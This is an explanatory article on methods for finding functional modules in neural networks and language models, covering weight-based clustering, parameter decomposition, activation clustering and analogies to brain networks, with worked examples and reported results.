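# Finding functional modules in neural networks and deciding which to study first

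## What a functional module is

A functional module of a neural network is a set of units that do one kind of job and matter much less for other jobs. A unit is one numbered entry in the output of one layer. If a language model had a functional module for arithmetic, switching off its units would ruin the model's arithmetic but leave its grammar mostly intact. The idea comes from brain research, where damage in one place can make a patient lose a single ability, such as recognising faces. Researchers now look for modules in large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers choose how a model trains, but they don't design these modules, because training determines the model's internal organisation.

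Searching for functional modules is attractive because a model with billions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, has millions of neurons. Davies and Khakzar (2024) write in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* that nobody has the computing power to analyse every neuron in detail, and that there is no generally accepted method for deciding which ones to analyse.

One answer is to divide a model into parts that do distinct jobs, test whether the parts are real, and only then begin the slow work of explaining how a few of them compute. Part of the appeal is safety. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, has argued that locating a dangerous ability may help even before anyone can explain it. The proposal works only if mapping the parts coarsely takes much less work than explaining them in detail, and if a model's abilities separate well enough for the map to be meaningful.

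### Inside a transformer

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long list of numbers for each one. This running list is the residual stream. The model processes it in a stack of layers, each with an attention part and a feed-forward part, and each part reads the stream and adds its own output to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the step for layer ℓ, leaving out some rescaling, as

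h′ℓ = hℓ₋₁ + Attnℓ(hℓ₋₁)

hℓ = h′ℓ + MLPℓ(h′ℓ)

where h is the residual stream, Attn the attention part and MLP the feed-forward part. Because the parts only ever add, the stream at any depth equals the token's starting representation plus everything that earlier parts have written. Any later part can in principle read what any earlier part wrote. The architecture puts up few walls between one job and another, so if functions do separate, the separation has to come from training.

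The attention part has several attention heads that work in parallel. For each token, a head computes how much weight to give the other tokens available to it and moves information from them accordingly. The feed-forward part processes each token separately. It computes W₂σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂, where W₁ and W₂ are tables of weights, b₁ and b₂ are constants, and σ is a simple nonlinear function, such as one that turns negative numbers into zero. Each row of W₁ belongs to one neuron. The neuron takes a weighted sum of the stream, passes it through σ to get its activation, and writes a fixed pattern back into the stream in proportion to that activation.

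A feature is a property of the input, or of the model's own state, that the activations encode. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they are active for several unrelated things, which makes them harder to interpret than a neuron that is active only at the word "blue". So researchers often look for features in directions instead. A direction is a vector in activation space, which has one axis for each unit, and it usually involves many units. To measure how strongly a feature is present, researchers multiply each activation by the matching entry of the feature's direction and add up the products.

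Representing features as directions may also explain why neurons are polysemantic. A layer with two neurons has room for only two perpendicular directions, but three features can share it if their directions are 120 degrees apart, at (1, 0), (−½, √3/2) and (−½, −√3/2). When only the first feature is present, its own reading is 1 and the other two readings are −½, so a function that sets negative numbers to zero removes the interference. The readings become inaccurate when several features are present at once, so this arrangement suits rare features. The first neuron responds to all three features, which makes it polysemantic. Encoding more features than there are neurons is called superposition. In spaces with thousands of dimensions, a great many directions can be nearly perpendicular, so the features interfere less.

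Superposition remains a hypothesis about large language models. Barez and colleagues cite work from 2024 in which polysemantic neurons appeared even though the network had enough neurons to give each feature its own. Whatever their cause, polysemantic neurons make it harder to define modules as sets of neurons, because switching off one neuron may disturb several jobs. But if the features that share a neuron mostly serve the same kind of job, a set of neurons can still be a clean functional module, even though no neuron in it has a single meaning.

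The usual tool for undoing superposition is the sparse autoencoder, a small extra network that rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a very large dictionary. This reconstruction loses information, which is a drawback of working at this level of detail. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) reports that when researchers replaced activations in OpenAI's GPT-4 with a reconstruction from a dictionary of 16 million directions, the model's predictions became as poor as those of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

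A full explanation usually describes a circuit, the connected components that carry out one specific computation, step by step. In a well-known example, two attention heads together continue a pattern that occurred earlier in the text. The first marks each token with the token before it, and the second uses these marks to find the token that followed the current one last time. Finding a functional module shows only where a kind of work happens, while describing a circuit shows how the model gets an answer. One module may contain many circuits, and a circuit may run through several modules.

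Sharkey and colleagues doubt that neurons, heads or layers are the natural units for dividing up a network, since heads, like neurons, respond to unrelated things and some representations span several layers. They say researchers can either decompose the network first and then ask what each piece does, or start from a role, such as tracking whether a sentence is true, and look for components that fill it. The search for functional modules uses both approaches.

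### Four meanings of "module"

Built-in modules are part of a network's design. In a mixture-of-experts model, for example, each layer has many separate feed-forward blocks, called experts, and a small router that sends each token to a few of them. Emergent modules form during training without anyone having built them in. There are two competing criteria for what counts as a module, whatever its origin. A structural module is a set of units strongly connected to each other and weakly connected to the rest. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021) measures this pattern in trained networks. A functional module is a set of units with a job of its own, however the units are wired.

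None of these properties guarantees another. A designer can separate the experts without any of them developing a recognisable function, because training rewards the router for good predictions, not for dividing the work cleanly. Béna and Goodman (2025) write in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* that recent networks are modular in the sense that they are built from a few repeated blocks, but it is unclear whether they are functionally modular in the way the brain is thought to be.

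Functions can also separate in a network with no built-in divisions. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) cites two earlier cases. An image network that learned to recognise both faces and objects split into two sub-networks, one for each. A small recurrent network (one that feeds its own state back into itself) that learned many tasks developed groups of neurons that were each active in only one task.

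The most common mistake is to infer function from structure, by assuming that strongly connected neurons work on the same thing. *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization* (Béna and Goodman, 2021) shows how badly this inference can fail. Béna and Goodman built a network from two halves of 100 neurons each. Every neuron connects to every other neuron in its half, but only a fraction p of the possible connections between the halves are allowed. Each half sees its own image of a handwritten digit. The network has to report one of the digits if both are odd or both are even, and the other digit if they differ. The efficient arrangement is for each half to recognise its own digit and send the other half a single bit indicating whether that digit is odd or even.

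To measure structural modularity they used Q, a standard score that compares the number of connections inside groups with the number expected if the same connections fell at random. For two equal groups it comes to

Q = ½ · (1 − p)/(1 + p)

which is 0 when the halves are fully interconnected and ½ when nothing joins them. The authors then measured specialisation in three ways. One was to freeze the network, retrain only a narrow output stage on one half, and see whether that half could report its own digit better than the other half's. At Q = 0.35, which works out at about 18 per cent of the possible cross-connections, they found little or no specialisation on any measure. Two of the three measures began to rise only above Q = 0.49, where fewer than 100 of the 10,000 possible connections in each direction remain. Below that, neurons packed into one densely wired half were processing two digits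 that have almost nothing to do with each other. The 2025 paper repeats the finding with halves of 25 neurons, which specialise only weakly even when Q exceeds 0.4.

These toy networks show that a good wiring score is no evidence that modules do separate jobs until someone has tested what each module does. We cannot tell from them how often structure and function fail to match in a language model.

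Neurons can share a function without being connected. For example, two neurons in the same feed-forward layer have no connection between them, but both may help process grammar. *Clustering units in neural networks* (2022) therefore takes the algorithm that others apply to a table of connections and applies it to a table of similarities between units. The resulting groups are candidates for functional modules.

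### Where the idea comes from

In 1962, the economist Herbert Simon stated the wiring version in a general form, calling such systems nearly decomposable. Suppose a building has solid walls between its rooms and thin partitions dividing each room into cubicles, and every cubicle starts at a different temperature. The temperature evens out within each room in hours, but across the whole building it takes days. In a table of how fast heat passes between each pair of cubicles, the large numbers form one block per room, and the numbers outside the blocks are close to zero. Each room behaves almost independently over short periods, and over long periods it responds only to the average temperatures of the other rooms, so one reading per room is enough to track the building's slow changes.

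Researchers map a neural network in the hope that they can likewise study one part in detail and summarise the rest. But cubicles only exchange heat, so the strength of the coupling fully describes how they interact. Connections in a neural network carry different kinds of information, and a few of them can be enough to entangle two jobs, as they did in the digit experiment.

In psychology, "module" has had a stricter meaning since 1983, when the philosopher Jerry Fodor published *The Modularity of Mind*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009) lists his nine marks of a mental module, including speed, automatic operation and a restricted subject matter. The most important is informational encapsulation, which means that a module cannot use information held elsewhere in the mind. For example, in the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal because of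 the arrowheads at their ends, and they still look unequal after the viewer has measured them. Fodor thought that perception and language worked this way and that reasoning did not. Most of what researchers look for in language models would not meet his standard.

Evolutionary psychologists later loosened the term to cover any cognitive system with a specific evolved function, whether or not it is encapsulated (Samuels 2026, *Modularity*). The term is looser still when applied to language models, whose functional modules have no evolved purpose. Samuels also describes an old complaint against "faculties", the ancestors of modules, that explaining the capacity to reason by a faculty of reason only describes the capacity again. Similarly, attributing a model's grasp of other people's beliefs to its "theory-of-mind module" explains nothing by itself, and the label is useful only if it leads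 to an account of what the module does.

The methods for finding functional modules came from neuroscience. In 1861 the French physician Paul Broca announced that the left frontal lobe was the seat of speech, and for a century afterwards lesions, or areas of damage, were the main evidence about which part of the brain does what. Some patients lose the ability to recognise faces and others lose colour vision, while the rest of the mind may be normal. The most persuasive evidence is a double dissociation, in which damage to one part harms one ability and spares another, while damage elsewhere does the reverse. Brain imaging made it possible to study healthy people by tracking changes in blood flow as they perform a task. It shows which regions are active together, but not what they contribute. Béna and Goodman borrow a comparison to a picture of a car's speedometer, which shows the car's speed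 but not how the engine works.

One anatomical region can contain two functions, as Broca's area does. In *Language-Selective and Domain-General Regions Lie Side by Side within Broca's Area*, Fedorenko, Duncan and Kanwisher (2012) scanned forty people while they read sentences and lists of made-up words, and while they did easier and harder versions of other tasks. One patch of Broca's area was more active for sentences than for made-up words and responded little to the other tasks. The patches around it were more active for the harder version of every task, including arithmetic and working memory. A stroke in Broca's area will usually damage both kinds of patch, which helps explain why the effects of such strokes had been so hard to interpret. A transformer layer could easily contain two functions as well.

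### The four brain networks

The exact position of these patches varies from person to person, so researchers find them in each individual with a localizer, a pair of stimulus sets, only one of which requires the ability being studied. *An efficient multifunction fMRI localizer for high-level visual, auditory, and cognitive regions* describes a scan that finds a set of these patches in 14 minutes. Four brain networks matter for the work on language models because Han and colleagues sort their 46 test tasks by these networks.

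The language network lies in left frontal and temporal areas and finds words and combines them. In *The language network responds robustly to sentences across tasks*, 52 people read sentences and made-up words under six sets of instructions, and comparing the two picked out the same places every time. The theory-of-mind network is active when people reason about what others believe, want, intend or feel. The intuitive physics network is active when they predict how objects will behave, such as whether a stack will fall.

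Unlike the other networks, the multiple-demand network is defined by effort rather than subject matter. *A Domain-General Cognitive Core Defined in Multimodally Parcellated Human Cortex* (Assem, Glasser and colleagues, 2020) used scans of 449 people to locate its core in ten separate areas of each hemisphere. People use the network for mathematics, logic and computer code, so Han and colleagues match it with formal reasoning. The match is loose because people also use the network to remember locations and suppress habitual responses, and the neurons a language model uses for sums and code might do neither.

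The intuitive physics network is the least clearly separate of the four. *Distinct and shared neural resources between processing of dynamic physical objects* reports that regions which respond more to moving objects than to social agents also become more active when people hold many locations in memory, and that people with stronger responses did better at the memory task. On this evidence, a language model whose neurons for physical reasoning overlapped with those for other tasks would be similar to the brain in this respect.

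## Grouping neurons by the strength of their connections

Structural modules are easier to look for than functional ones because the search requires only a trained network's weights, not test inputs or a guess about which jobs the network does. Researchers at Berkeley searched for structural modules in image classifiers in 2020 and 2021, then checked whether the clusters they found did different things.

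### Turning a network into a graph

In *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, Daniel Filan and colleagues represent a network as a graph, which is a set of nodes joined by edges. Each neuron, input pixel and output is a node. An edge joins two neurons in neighbouring layers, and its weight is the absolute value of the network's weight between them, so a strongly negative connection counts as much as a strongly positive one. In convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image, each node is the whole output of one filter.

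A neuron's degree is the total weight of its edges. To score a way of splitting the graph into clusters X₁ to X_k, they use the normalised cut, or n-cut:

n-cut = Σᵢ W(Xᵢ, rest) / vol(Xᵢ)

W(Xᵢ, rest) is the total weight of the edges that leave cluster i, and vol(Xᵢ) is the total degree of its neurons. Lower scores mean better splits. Without dividing by vol(Xᵢ), the best split would often separate one weakly connected neuron from the rest. The division makes a single-neuron cluster add a full 1 to the score, since all of the neuron's edge weight leaves the cluster.

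Suppose six neurons form two triangles. Every edge inside a triangle has weight 1, and one edge of weight 0.2 joins the triangles. (A real feed-forward network has no triangles, because neurons in the same layer don't connect, but the arithmetic works the same way.) Four neurons have degree 2 and the two on the joining edge have degree 2.2, so the degrees in each triangle sum to 6.2. Splitting the graph into its triangles gives a score of 0.2/6.2 + 0.2/6.2, or about 0.06. Now swap two neurons, one from each triangle, that aren't on the joining edge. Four edges of weight 1 now run between the groups as well as the joining edge, and the score rises to 4.2/6.2 + 4.2/6.2, or about 1.35. Dividing the score by the number of clusters gives the average share of a cluster's edge weight that leaves it, which is 3 per cent for the original split and 68 per cent after the swap.

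Six neurons can form two groups of three in only ten ways, but for a real network nobody can try every split. Spectral clustering finds a good one approximately, in four steps:

1. Put the edge weights into a table A and the degrees on the diagonal of an otherwise empty table D.
2. Compute L = D − A, and divide each row by that neuron's degree.
3. Find the k eigenvectors of the result with the smallest eigenvalues. An eigenvector is a list of numbers, here one per neuron, that the matrix only rescales, and the eigenvalue is the scaling factor.
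4. Treat each neuron's k numbers as coordinates, and use k-means, a standard algorithm that gathers nearby points around k centres, to sort the neurons into clusters.

The method works because L measures how much the numbers assigned to connected neurons differ. If x is the list of these numbers, then xᵀLx is the sum, over all edges, of the edge weight times (xᵢ − xⱼ)². This sum is small when strongly connected neurons have similar numbers, and the eigenvectors with small eigenvalues are the lists that come closest to this. For the two triangles, the first eigenvector gives every neuron the same number, so it doesn't separate them. The second is roughly (1, 1, 0.88, −0.88, −1, −1), which is positive for one triangle and negative for the other.

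### Trained networks compared with shuffled ones

Any uneven set of weights can be split into clusters to some extent, so a low n-cut alone is weak evidence of modularity. Filan and colleagues therefore randomly shuffled the weights within each layer, clustered the shuffled networks in the same way, and checked whether the trained network had a lower n-cut. Shuffling changes only the arrangement of the weights, not their number or sizes.

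One set of small networks had four hidden layers of 256 neurons and classified pictures of handwritten digits or clothes. After ordinary training came pruning, which removes the smallest weights as training continues, in this case until 90 per cent were gone. Some networks also trained with dropout, which switches off random neurons at each step. With four clusters, the pruned networks scored as follows:

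| Images | Dropout | n-cut, trained | n-cut, shuffled | Networks below all 320 shuffles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | no | 2.00 | 2.04 | 7 of 10 |
| Digits | yes | 1.84 | 2.04 | 10 of 10 |
| Clothes | no | 1.88 | 1.99 | 10 of 10 |
| Clothes | yes | 1.73 | 2.01 | 10 of 10 |

Dropout made the networks easier to divide. This is surprising because dropout discourages a neuron from relying on a few particular others, so one would expect it to spread the connections out.

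The differences are reliable but small. The first version of the work, *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), gives scores of 2.3 to 2.45 for untrained networks and calls the trained ones "still rather monolithic". Even in the best row of the table, about 43 per cent of a typical cluster's edge weight leaves the cluster.

The same paper gives some evidence that learning, rather than the training procedure itself, causes the pattern. Networks that failed to learn random labels for random images were no more clusterable after pruning than their shuffles. When there were few enough images for the networks to memorise, all ten were more clusterable than every shuffle.

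Results for larger image classifiers were mixed. Six networks trained on ImageNet (photographs in a thousand categories) were reliably more clusterable than 99 of their 100 shuffles. But mid-sized networks trained on CIFAR-10 (small photographs) were no more clusterable after training than at initialisation unless they had also been pruned, which is not standard practice. All of this concerns image classifiers, and pre-trained models more generally tend to form highly enmeshed clusters.

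The score has its own weaknesses. Some networks had an n-cut near zero only because a few neurons had become almost disconnected from the rest, and Filan and colleagues retrained those networks until the score rose. Edge weights can also change without affecting what the network computes. If σ turns negative numbers into zero, multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by ten and dividing its outgoing weights by ten leaves every output the same but gives the clustering algorithm a different graph.

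### Whether the clusters have distinct functions

In *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) tested what clusters of this kind do. They split each cluster by layer and compared each piece with 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer.

Hod and colleagues call a group of neurons important if ablating it, which means setting all the weights into and out of its neurons to zero, lowers the network's accuracy. They call a group coherent if its neurons respond to the same thing, and they measured this in several ways. They checked whether ablating the group hurt some classes of image much more than others. They also constructed an image to excite the whole group as strongly as possible, reasoning that a single image can't do this well if the neurons respond to unrelated things. They then checked whether the network assigned that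 image confidently to one class.

More clusters were highly important than chance would predict, but the typical cluster was often no more important than a random group of neurons. On an importance scale from 0 to 2, where 1 means the same as a random group, the clusters found from the weights of VGG-16, an ImageNet classifier, averaged 1.21. Those from a similar network trained on CIFAR-10 averaged 0.68. In that network, a few clusters were very important, but many were less important than randomly chosen neurons.

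When images were constructed to excite a group of neurons as strongly as possible, the weight-based clusters in the ImageNet networks responded roughly 10 to 20 per cent more strongly than random groups did. In the class test, however, the gap between the worst-hit and least-hit class was on average smaller for the clusters than for random groups, in every network and with every clustering method. So the clusters seem to contain neurons that respond to related visual features, but they don't correspond to tasks such as recognising dogs.

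The clusters may specialize in something other than classes. A network might well divide its work into detecting edges, textures and shapes, which nearly every class needs, and then ablating one cluster should hurt all classes about equally. But the case for functional modules is still incomplete, because a functional module has to matter much less for other jobs than for its own. Neither a drop in overall accuracy nor a strong response to one image tests this. The clusters failed the class test, which comes closest to measuring this selectivity.

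Hod and colleagues also built graphs from correlations between neurons' activations, and found no clear difference in how often the resulting clusters stood out. They recommend the procedure as a screen for groups that deserve closer study. It can do that, but it doesn't identify what a group does. Filan's thesis, *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks*, which later brought this work together, repeats that only some of the groups are important and coherent.

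### The trouble with indivisible neurons

Spectral clustering puts each neuron in exactly one cluster. If superposition gives a neuron several unrelated functions, no single cluster is right for it.

The two triangles show how much this can distort the score. We can add a seventh neuron that takes part in both jobs, with an edge of weight 1 to each of the other six. Three of its edges then run to the other cluster whichever triangle it joins, so the best available n-cut rises from 0.06 to about 0.56, even though the jobs are no more entangled than before. If we could divide the seventh neuron into two nodes, each with the edges that serve one job, the score would fall to about 0.03.

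The problem affects any method that treats neurons as the smallest parts, including methods that group them by activity or select them by their effect on an answer. In an extreme case from Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, a network with 50 neurons learns to compute 100 functions, one for each input. The function for input i is xᵢ + ReLU(xᵢ), where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The network spreads each function over several neurons and uses each neuron for several functions. Fifty neurons can't form 100 separate groups, so any way of partitioning them must miss most of the structure. Sharing is less of a problem for finding functional modules if the functions that share a neuron belong to the same kind of job.

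### Splitting the weights instead

Parameter decomposition avoids the problem by dividing the weights. The method flattens all of a network's weights into one long vector θ* and aims to write it as a sum of vectors of the same length, P₁ + P₂ + … + P_C, each of which does one small piece of the network's work. Because these components are summed, two of them can each contribute part of the same weight, and a neuron can belong to many components. A component can also span several layers. For example, if a network has stored the fact that the sky is blue, some vector in parameter space should hold that fact, and removing the vector should change the output only when the output depends on that fact.

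There are endless ways to write a vector as a sum, so everything depends on which sums the method prefers. The first version, which Braun and colleagues call attribution-based parameter decomposition, looks for the shortest description of what the network does. It trains the components on three objectives together:

- Faithfulness: the components must add up to the original weights, so the method penalises the mean squared difference between θ* and ΣP_c.
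- Minimality: for each input, the method estimates from gradients how much each component affects the output, adds up only the k most influential, and penalises any difference between the output of this reduced network and that of the original.
- Simplicity: each component in use should involve few directions in few layers.

The simplicity objective relies on the rank of a matrix. A rank-one matrix has the form uvᵀ, so it reads its input along a single direction v and writes its output along a single direction u. Every matrix is a sum of rank-one matrices, and its rank is the smallest number needed. Since rank is awkward to train on, the method penalises Σλᵖ, where the λ are the matrix's singular values (the strengths of its rank-one pieces) and p is between 0 and 1.

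On the network with 50 neurons and 100 functions, this produced a component for each function. Braun and colleagues then ran the network with a random half of the components ablated. The output hardly changed if they kept the components needed for the input, but was badly wrong if they removed them. Some components also carried traces of a second function.

The method was too expensive for anything larger. Each component takes as much memory as the whole network, and results depend heavily on k, which nobody knows in advance for a real model. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, fixed both faults. They split each weight matrix directly into rank-one pieces, or subcomponents, and replaced k with a learned number g between 0 and 1 that predicts how necessary each subcomponent is for a given input. During training, each subcomponent is multiplied by

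m = g + (1 − g)r

where r is a fresh random number between 0 and 1. A subcomponent with g = 1 always stays at full strength, while one with g = 0 may shrink by any amount. The output has to stay the same throughout, and a penalty pushes every g towards zero, so g can stay high only where the network really uses the subcomponent.

Two subcomponents might cancel each other out, so that removing both changes nothing even though the network uses each of them. Removing them by different random amounts guards against mistaking them for unused.

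The new method recovered the known structure of several toy networks, including some on which the old one had failed. In the 50-neuron network, both methods found 100 pieces in the weights leading into the neurons, but the old method also divided the outgoing weights into 100 pieces, while the new one found a single large component there. Bushnaq and colleagues attribute this difference to a badly chosen k. Such a difference would be much harder to resolve in a language model, where nobody knows the right answer.

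### How far parameter decomposition has scaled

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026) applied the method to a complete but very small language model, with four layers and 67 million parameters. It decomposed all 24 weight matrices in those layers, leaving out only the tables that convert tokens to and from vectors. Training used both random ablations and adversarial ones, which are chosen by searching for the combination of supposedly unnecessary subcomponents whose removal does the most harm. The decomposition used about 10,000 of the 38,912 subcomponents it was allowed, and processing an average token required 205.

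Many of these subcomponents respond to recognisable kinds of text, and in the attention layers they typically span several heads, which supports the doubts about treating heads as natural units. However, the decomposition copies the original model imperfectly. With the unnecessary subcomponents ablated by random amounts, the model predicted text about as well as the original had after 27 per cent of its training. With only the necessary ones left, it did about as well as the original had after 8 to 12 per cent. In the harsher adversarial test, which searched for a damaging combination of ablations, the divergence from the original model's predictions was 0.83 after 20 steps and 25 after 160, by which point the predictions bore little resemblance to the original's. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness would not be desirable, but accept that the decomposition is "clearly not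 at all robust" to the longer search.

When the researchers announced *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, they called the approach "more-or-less ready" for models that people care about. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) tested that claim in September by applying the approach to single matrices from Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-3-8B, models with about two and eight billion parameters. A language model judge saw four texts on which a component was active and one from another component, and had to pick the odd one out. For the adversarial method's components, the judge succeeded 20 per cent of the time on Gemma and 22 per cent on Qwen, compared with 20 per cent for guessing.

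Cao and colleagues propose a method on which the judge scored 62 and 57 per cent. It ties each component to a feature in the model's activations and trains the components to reproduce the output of their own matrix, without using an error signal from the end of the model. They used it to decompose all 72 matrices of GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019, into 442,368 components, but have decomposed only one matrix in each of the larger models. They made the comparison with the adversarial method themselves, and that method competes with their own. Their method also drops the requirement that unused components be removable in any combination, so its results support a weaker claim about what the model really computes.

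Parameter decomposition currently gives too much detail for someone who wants a coarse map. The 67-million-parameter model has 12,288 feed-forward neurons, and the decomposition replaces them and the attention weights with about 10,000 subcomponents. These are cleaner than neurons, but there are nearly as many of them. Grouping them into modules would take another round of clustering, with the subcomponents as nodes. Bushnaq and colleagues provide an algorithm for this but seldom used it, because they found most subcomponents interpretable on their own.

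A single piece can still have a surprisingly large effect. According to *Exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition*, adjusting one scaling factor is enough to destroy the 67-million-parameter model's ability to predict German text. One would expect this from part of a German module, though changing a real German module would also have to leave the model's ability to predict other languages intact.

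The other obstacle is the amount of computation required, and one way to reduce it is to decide what to study before decomposing anything. In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey decompose only the weights that handle a chosen set of inputs and leave everything else in one large component. They extracted the part of a four-layer model that processes CSS, the code that sets the appearance of web pages, using about 7 per cent of the computation needed for the published decomposition of the model. In a twelve-layer model, they removed and rewrote memorised passages with negligible effects on other text. The saving depends on already knowing which inputs matter, so a coarse map from some less computationally intensive method would have to come first.

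## Grouping neurons by shared activity

Recording which neurons are active takes far less computation than decomposing a model's weights, because it only requires running the model on a collection of texts. An algorithm can then group neurons that behave alike. The researcher doesn't need to list the model's abilities beforehand, but it is difficult to decide what should count as similar behavior.

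### Similar causes and similar effects

Suppose two neurons in a language model are both active on football reports. One raises the probability of the word "goal", and the other helps close the quotation marks after a manager's remark. Their activity looks similar, but they have different effects. In *Clustering units in neural networks*, Lange, Rolnick and Kording use "upstream" for similarity in what drives two units and "downstream" for similarity in what the units affect. They tested whether both kinds of similarity lead to the same modules.

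They trained more than 300 small networks to recognise handwritten digits and compared every pair of units in a layer using four measures:

- Covariance (upstream) is |Σₖ(hᵢ(xₖ) − h̄ᵢ)(hⱼ(xₖ) − h̄ⱼ)| / (n − 1), where hᵢ(xₖ) is unit i's activation on image k and h̄ᵢ is its average over all n images. It is large when the two units rise and fall together.
- Input sensitivity (upstream) is large when changing the same pixels would change both units.
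- Output sensitivity (downstream) is large when changing either unit would change the same outputs.
- The loss Hessian (downstream) averages ∂²L/∂hᵢ∂hⱼ, where L is the network's error. It is large when the effect of changing one unit depends on the other.

For each measure, they searched for the grouping with the highest Q, the score that Béna and Goodman used for wiring, but calculated it from similarities instead of connections. The upstream measures gave largely similar groupings, as did the downstream measures, but the upstream groupings had little in common with the downstream ones. The same happened in wider and deeper networks, and training brought the two only slightly closer. Lange and colleagues caution that digit recognition may have no meaningful modular solution, and that the two kinds of similarity may match better in larger networks with more structured tasks. Without evidence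 of such a match, a group found from activity shows what excites its neurons but is only weak evidence of what those neurons do.

In the same experiment, dropout made networks easier to divide, raising Q sharply while hardly changing the number of clusters. Lange and colleagues concluded that dropout turns the units in each cluster into near-copies of one another, perhaps so that the network can still work when some are switched off. A high Q can therefore come from redundancy, without any division of labour.

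### Partitioning neurons and texts together

Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, apply the upstream approach to whole language models. They studied the feed-forward neurons of three Qwen2.5 models (1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters) using 8,400 instructions and questions, split equally among seven categories: coding, mathematics, linguistics, knowledge, translation, ethics and writing. They used 7,000 to find modules and kept the rest for testing.

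For each neuron and text, they averaged the size of the neuron's activation over all the tokens. They then rescaled each neuron's averages to have mean zero and standard deviation one, so that neurons with large activations wouldn't dominate. The result is a table A with a row for each neuron and a column for each text. The task is to divide the neurons into K sets U₁ to U_K, and the texts into K matching sets S₁ to S_K, so that each set of neurons is especially active on its own texts. The objective is the product of two scores:

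L = ξ · B

ξ = Σₖ Σ(i in Uₖ, j in Sₖ) Aᵢⱼ / Σₖ |Uₖ||Sₖ|

B = K / Σₖ 1/(|Uₖ||Sₖ|)

Here |Uₖ| and |Sₖ| are the numbers of neurons and texts in module k. The first score, ξ, is the average activation over all pairs of a neuron and a text in the same module. Used alone, it tends to produce one huge module and several tiny ones, so B favors modules of similar size. B is the harmonic mean of the modules' sizes, so a single small module lowers it sharply. For example, with 100 neurons and 100 texts, two modules of 50 by 50 give B = 2,500, while a module of 90 by 90 and another of 10 by 10 give only about 198.

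There are far too many partitions to try, so Yu and colleagues use an alternating algorithm called IterD:

1. Start from a rough partition, for instance one made by k-means.
2. Hold the texts fixed, take the neurons one at a time, and move each to the module that makes L highest.
3. Hold the neurons fixed and do the same for the texts.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until a full round moves nothing.

This finds a partition that no single move can improve, though a better one may exist.

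Yu and colleagues compared IterD with five standard clustering methods. As a second test, they described each text by K numbers, its average activation in each module, and trained a simple classifier to predict the text's category from them. Guessing would be right 14 per cent of the time. These are the results for the 7-billion-parameter model, with L in millions and accuracy from logistic regression:

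| Method | L, K = 10 | Accuracy, K = 10 | L, K = 20 | Accuracy, K = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-means | 13.1 | 70.7% | 0.4 | 79.3% |
| Mini-batch k-means | 12.5 | 73.4% | 0.6 | 79.9% |
| Agglomerative | 9.8 | 73.0% | 0.5 | 78.9% |
| Spectral | 1.3 | 61.4% | 0.0 | 77.3% |
| Spectral co-clustering | 16.9 | 64.9% | 4.3 | 77.8% |
| IterD | 25.2 | 75.4% | 9.0 | 81.8% |

IterD's large lead on L is expected, since it is the only method designed to maximise L. At K = 20, its L score is more than twenty times that of k-means, but its accuracy is only 2.5 percentage points higher. Nearly all of the difference in L comes from balance. B is 8.9 million for IterD and 0.5 million for k-means, while ξ is 1.01 and 0.90 respectively. IterD's modules are therefore much more even than those of k-means, and carry slightly more information about a text's category.

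### Naming the modules and splitting them further

To name a module, Yu and colleagues find the texts that activate its neurons most on average. They put the top texts for every module into one prompt and ask another language model what each group has in common. In an example with five modules, the answers were instructions that assign the model a persona or task, short direct queries, text in languages other than English, creative writing, and competitive programming problems.

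In the 3-billion-parameter model, raising K from 10 to 20 produced finer versions of the same themes. Several modules replaced the one for algorithmic programming, including one for analysing and debugging code and one for software and system programming. Separate modules for creative, formal and professional writing replaced a general writing module. Yu and colleagues interpret this as a hierarchy of functions. However, the algorithm does not force the smaller modules to fit inside the larger ones, and the evidence that they do is a comparison of labels and coloured maps of the neurons. Counting how many neurons from the old writing module ended up in the three new ones would be more convincing.

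Automatic labels of this kind can also be wrong. In *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025) at first relied on a language model's descriptions of each feature, written from the texts that activate it. None of the groups they obtained from prompts about Spain had a description that mentioned Spain, and some groups for translation languages had descriptions about programming.

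### Clustering features

Clustering the features found by a sparse autoencoder avoids some of the trouble with polysemantic neurons. Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Concepts*, did this for about 16,000 features from the middle of Gemma-2-2B. They ran 50,000 documents through the model, recorded which features were active in each block of 256 tokens, and measured how often two features occurred together with the phi coefficient:

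φ = (m₁₁m₀₀ − m₁₀m₀₁) / √(m₁•m₀•m•₁m•₀)

Here m₁₁ counts the blocks with both features, m₀₀ those with neither, and m₁₀ and m₀₁ those with only one. The terms under the root count the blocks with and without each feature. If two features each appear in 10 blocks out of 100 and share 8 of them, φ is about 0.78. If they share only one, the number expected by chance, φ is 0.

Spectral clustering into two groups separated features for code and mathematics from features for English prose. With three groups, the prose features split into one group for short messages and dialogue and another for scientific papers. Li and colleagues named each group after the type of document in which it was most active. The groups matched the geometry of the features' directions better than random baselines did, by 954 standard deviations in one test and 74 in another. This rules out coincidence, but it shows only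 that features that occur together tend to have similar directions.

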